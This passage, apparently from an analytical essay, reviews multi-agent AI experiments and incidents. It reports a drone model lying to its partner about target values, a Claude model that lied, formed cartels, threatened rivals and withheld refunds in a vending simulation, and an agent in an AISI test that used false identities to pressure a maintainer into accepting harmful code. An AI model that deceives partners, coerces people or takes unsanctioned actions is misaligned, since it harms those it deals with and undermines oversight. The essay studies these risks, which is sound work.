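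If the liar lies less often, the listener takes longer to catch it, but the lies also do less damage. Suppose two honest scouts cover everything the liar reports. If the liar lies half the time, it has a 6% chance of getting through four reports without being contradicted. If it lies one time in ten, it has a 35% chance of getting through ten.

Anthropic compared the models with a rule that trusts everyone and a rule that ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second rule. As the liar lied more often in the routing task, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

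This experiment tests the listener's ability to notice contradictions more than its ability to infer goals. The scripted liar had no goal, so there was no motive for the listener to discover. Unlike Sobel's enemy adviser, the liar also did not save its lies for an important decision.

A companion test shows that more suspicion doesn't always help. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. In 400 episodes per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models only 17–36% of the time.

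This second task didn't require any agent to hide a goal. The groups failed because agents didn't share what only they knew, or didn't insist on it once the others had agreed, or because the others didn't listen. An experimenter could easily mistake an agent's silence about a decisive fact for concealment.

Anthropic warns that a model that became more sceptical in general would do better with lying scouts but worse with lone witnesses. But Mythos 5 did best at both, so a model can improve at one without getting worse at the other.

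Training a model to be wary can have side effects. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a Claude model that Anthropic trained to resist hostile agents. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated competition between vending businesses, the model lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training together with training on business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out of the training for Opus 4.8. Because Anthropic removed both at once, the result doesn't show how much the training against hostile agents contributed.

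A model may also lie to a partner without being told to. In the survey-drone experiment from *Emergent Risks*, the drone that could see the map reported false values for 72 of the 128 targets it described to its partner. The rate of false reports ranged from 37.5% to 75% across the eight runs.

One published example shows how the drone benefited. In the first round, it told its partner that a target worth 1 was worth 2 and that a target worth 2 was worth 0. The partner took the first, leaving the second for the drone. Together they scored 3, the highest possible total, so the lie moved a point from one drone to the other without hurting the team. In the last round, the drone also described a hazard worth −1 as a target worth 1. The partner went elsewhere, but going there would have lowered the team's score, which both drones were supposed to care about most. So not all the false reports in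 the 72 were well calculated, and some may simply have been errors.

### Bargaining with unequal information

*Emergent Risks* also reports a bargaining experiment in which the researchers controlled how much one side knew about the other's payoffs. A supplier knew its own production cost, and a purchaser knew the most it could pay. The supplier went first, and there was no deal unless both named the same price within ten rounds. Each knew whether the other wanted a higher or lower price.

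In one set of negotiations, the cost was 40 and the purchaser's limit was 120. In the other, the cost was 70 and the limit was 150. A deal was therefore worth 80 to the two sides together in both sets. The purchaser never learned the supplier's cost, but the supplier received one of four levels of information about the purchaser:

- nothing extra;
- a vague hint that the purchase was urgent;
- confirmation that it was urgent and that no other supplier was available;
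- all of this, plus the purchaser's limit.

The supplier got its largest share of the gain of 80 when it knew the purchaser's limit. It got 56% in the first set, equivalent to a price of about 85, and 68% in the second, equivalent to about 124. An even split would have given it 50%. The purchaser's need and limit were therefore worth hiding, but the suppliers used only part of their advantage. In the first set, a supplier that could make a believable final offer of 119 would have taken 99% of the gain.

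Partial information had less regular effects. A vague hint of urgency slightly lowered the supplier's share in the first set and raised it in the second. In the second set, confirming the urgency without revealing the limit led to almost no agreements. This may be because the supplier knew it could push hard but not how far. It would then have been like the country that makes a low offer because it doesn't know how strong its rival is.

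The data are too limited to establish this. The researchers ran each condition only three times, and according to the caption of their chart of agreements, the data don't establish which group of runs belongs to which condition. The second set is the first with 30 added to both numbers, so bargainers who cared only about their gains would have behaved the same way in both. The differences between the sets therefore probably show roughly how much the results vary by chance or with the wording of the numbers.

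The finding about the purchaser's limit is somewhat more secure, because in both sets the supplier's share was highest when the supplier knew that limit. If information made no difference, this would still happen by chance about one time in 16. The finding also agrees with bargaining theory, which predicts that a side does worse when the other learns its limit.

### Agents outside the laboratory

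Field data on agents that trade with each other are scarce. The New Claw Times (2026) reports that Anthropic ran a week-long marketplace in its San Francisco office, where Claude agents bought and sold real goods for 69 employees. Agents using the stronger Opus model completed more deals and got better prices than those using Haiku. The employees with weaker agents didn't realise they were at a disadvantage.

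The agents differed in ability, not in goals, and everyone involved worked for the same company. The result still matters for hidden goals, because someone who can't tell that an agent has bargained badly probably also couldn't tell that it had bargained for the other side. Either way, the agent would produce a worse price and a plausible account of the negotiation.

One incident involving concealment resembles the software team's problem with the newcomer. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes an agent that offered harmful code to a real open-source project during a security test and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it was still trying to solve the test, as its operators had asked. It therefore hid an assigned goal from outsiders rather than forming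 its own. Anthropic similarly says that its models kept to their assigned exercises in separate incidents. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, after deliberately allowing internet access and disabling some safeguards. It can't yet say how far the agent believed that it was dealing with real people. In Stokel-Walker's article *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to saying that a system is "going rogue" when people had asked it to hack.

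### What copies of one model can show

Anthropic's migration study is good evidence that capable agents can mistake conflicting instructions for an attack, even though the researchers engineered the conflict. Anthropic was testing its own products, but that does little to weaken the evidence because the finding is unflattering. It is harder to say how often agents would make this mistake in an open deployment, where they come from different developers and work for people who have never met.

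Copies of one model tend to act alike. In one of Anthropic's other experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of work the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment. Anderson argues that correlated failures make situation-dependent misbehaviour more dangerous, because a situation that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the rest.

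This similarity could bias the migration results in either direction. If one copy tends to read a deleted file as sabotage, all three will, and the fight will start sooner than it would in a mixed group. But an agent should also find it easier to make peace with a copy of itself, which is likely to accept the kind of apology it would write. Because a truce needs all three agents to agree, replacing one copy with another developer's agent that never accepted truces would reduce the truce rate to zero.

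The 98% also doesn't measure the harder half of the problem, which is recognizing hostile agents. None of the agents began as a saboteur, so making peace was always sensible, and an agent that trusted everybody would have scored perfectly. In an open market, some of the agents that interfere with a server will be hostile, and the experiment doesn't test whether Mythos 5 would notice if one of them accepted a truce and kept interfering.

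The truce rate also does not seem to carry over to other situations. A model that apologises to its own copies may still deceive a stranger who is obstructing its task. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI recorded, including the attempt to deceive the maintainer, although the circumstances were very different and AISI had switched off filters that normally limit misuse.

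The source of the cooperation is also unclear. In a post on the forum LessWrong with the same title as the study, *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a reader guesses that Anthropic deliberately trained for it. If so, models from developers that didn't might behave more like Sonnet 4.6.

A test would be more informative about open deployments if it mixed models from several developers and included a few real saboteurs among agents with legitimate but conflicting tasks. In half of the runs, researchers would also tell the agents about each other's tasks. Comparing the two halves would show how much worse the agents do without that information. Researchers could use the saboteurs to distinguish models that make peace because they understand the other side from models that make peace with anyone. Developers currently publish little of this kind, and Anderson found that the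 system cards released with new models contain almost no multi-agent evaluations.
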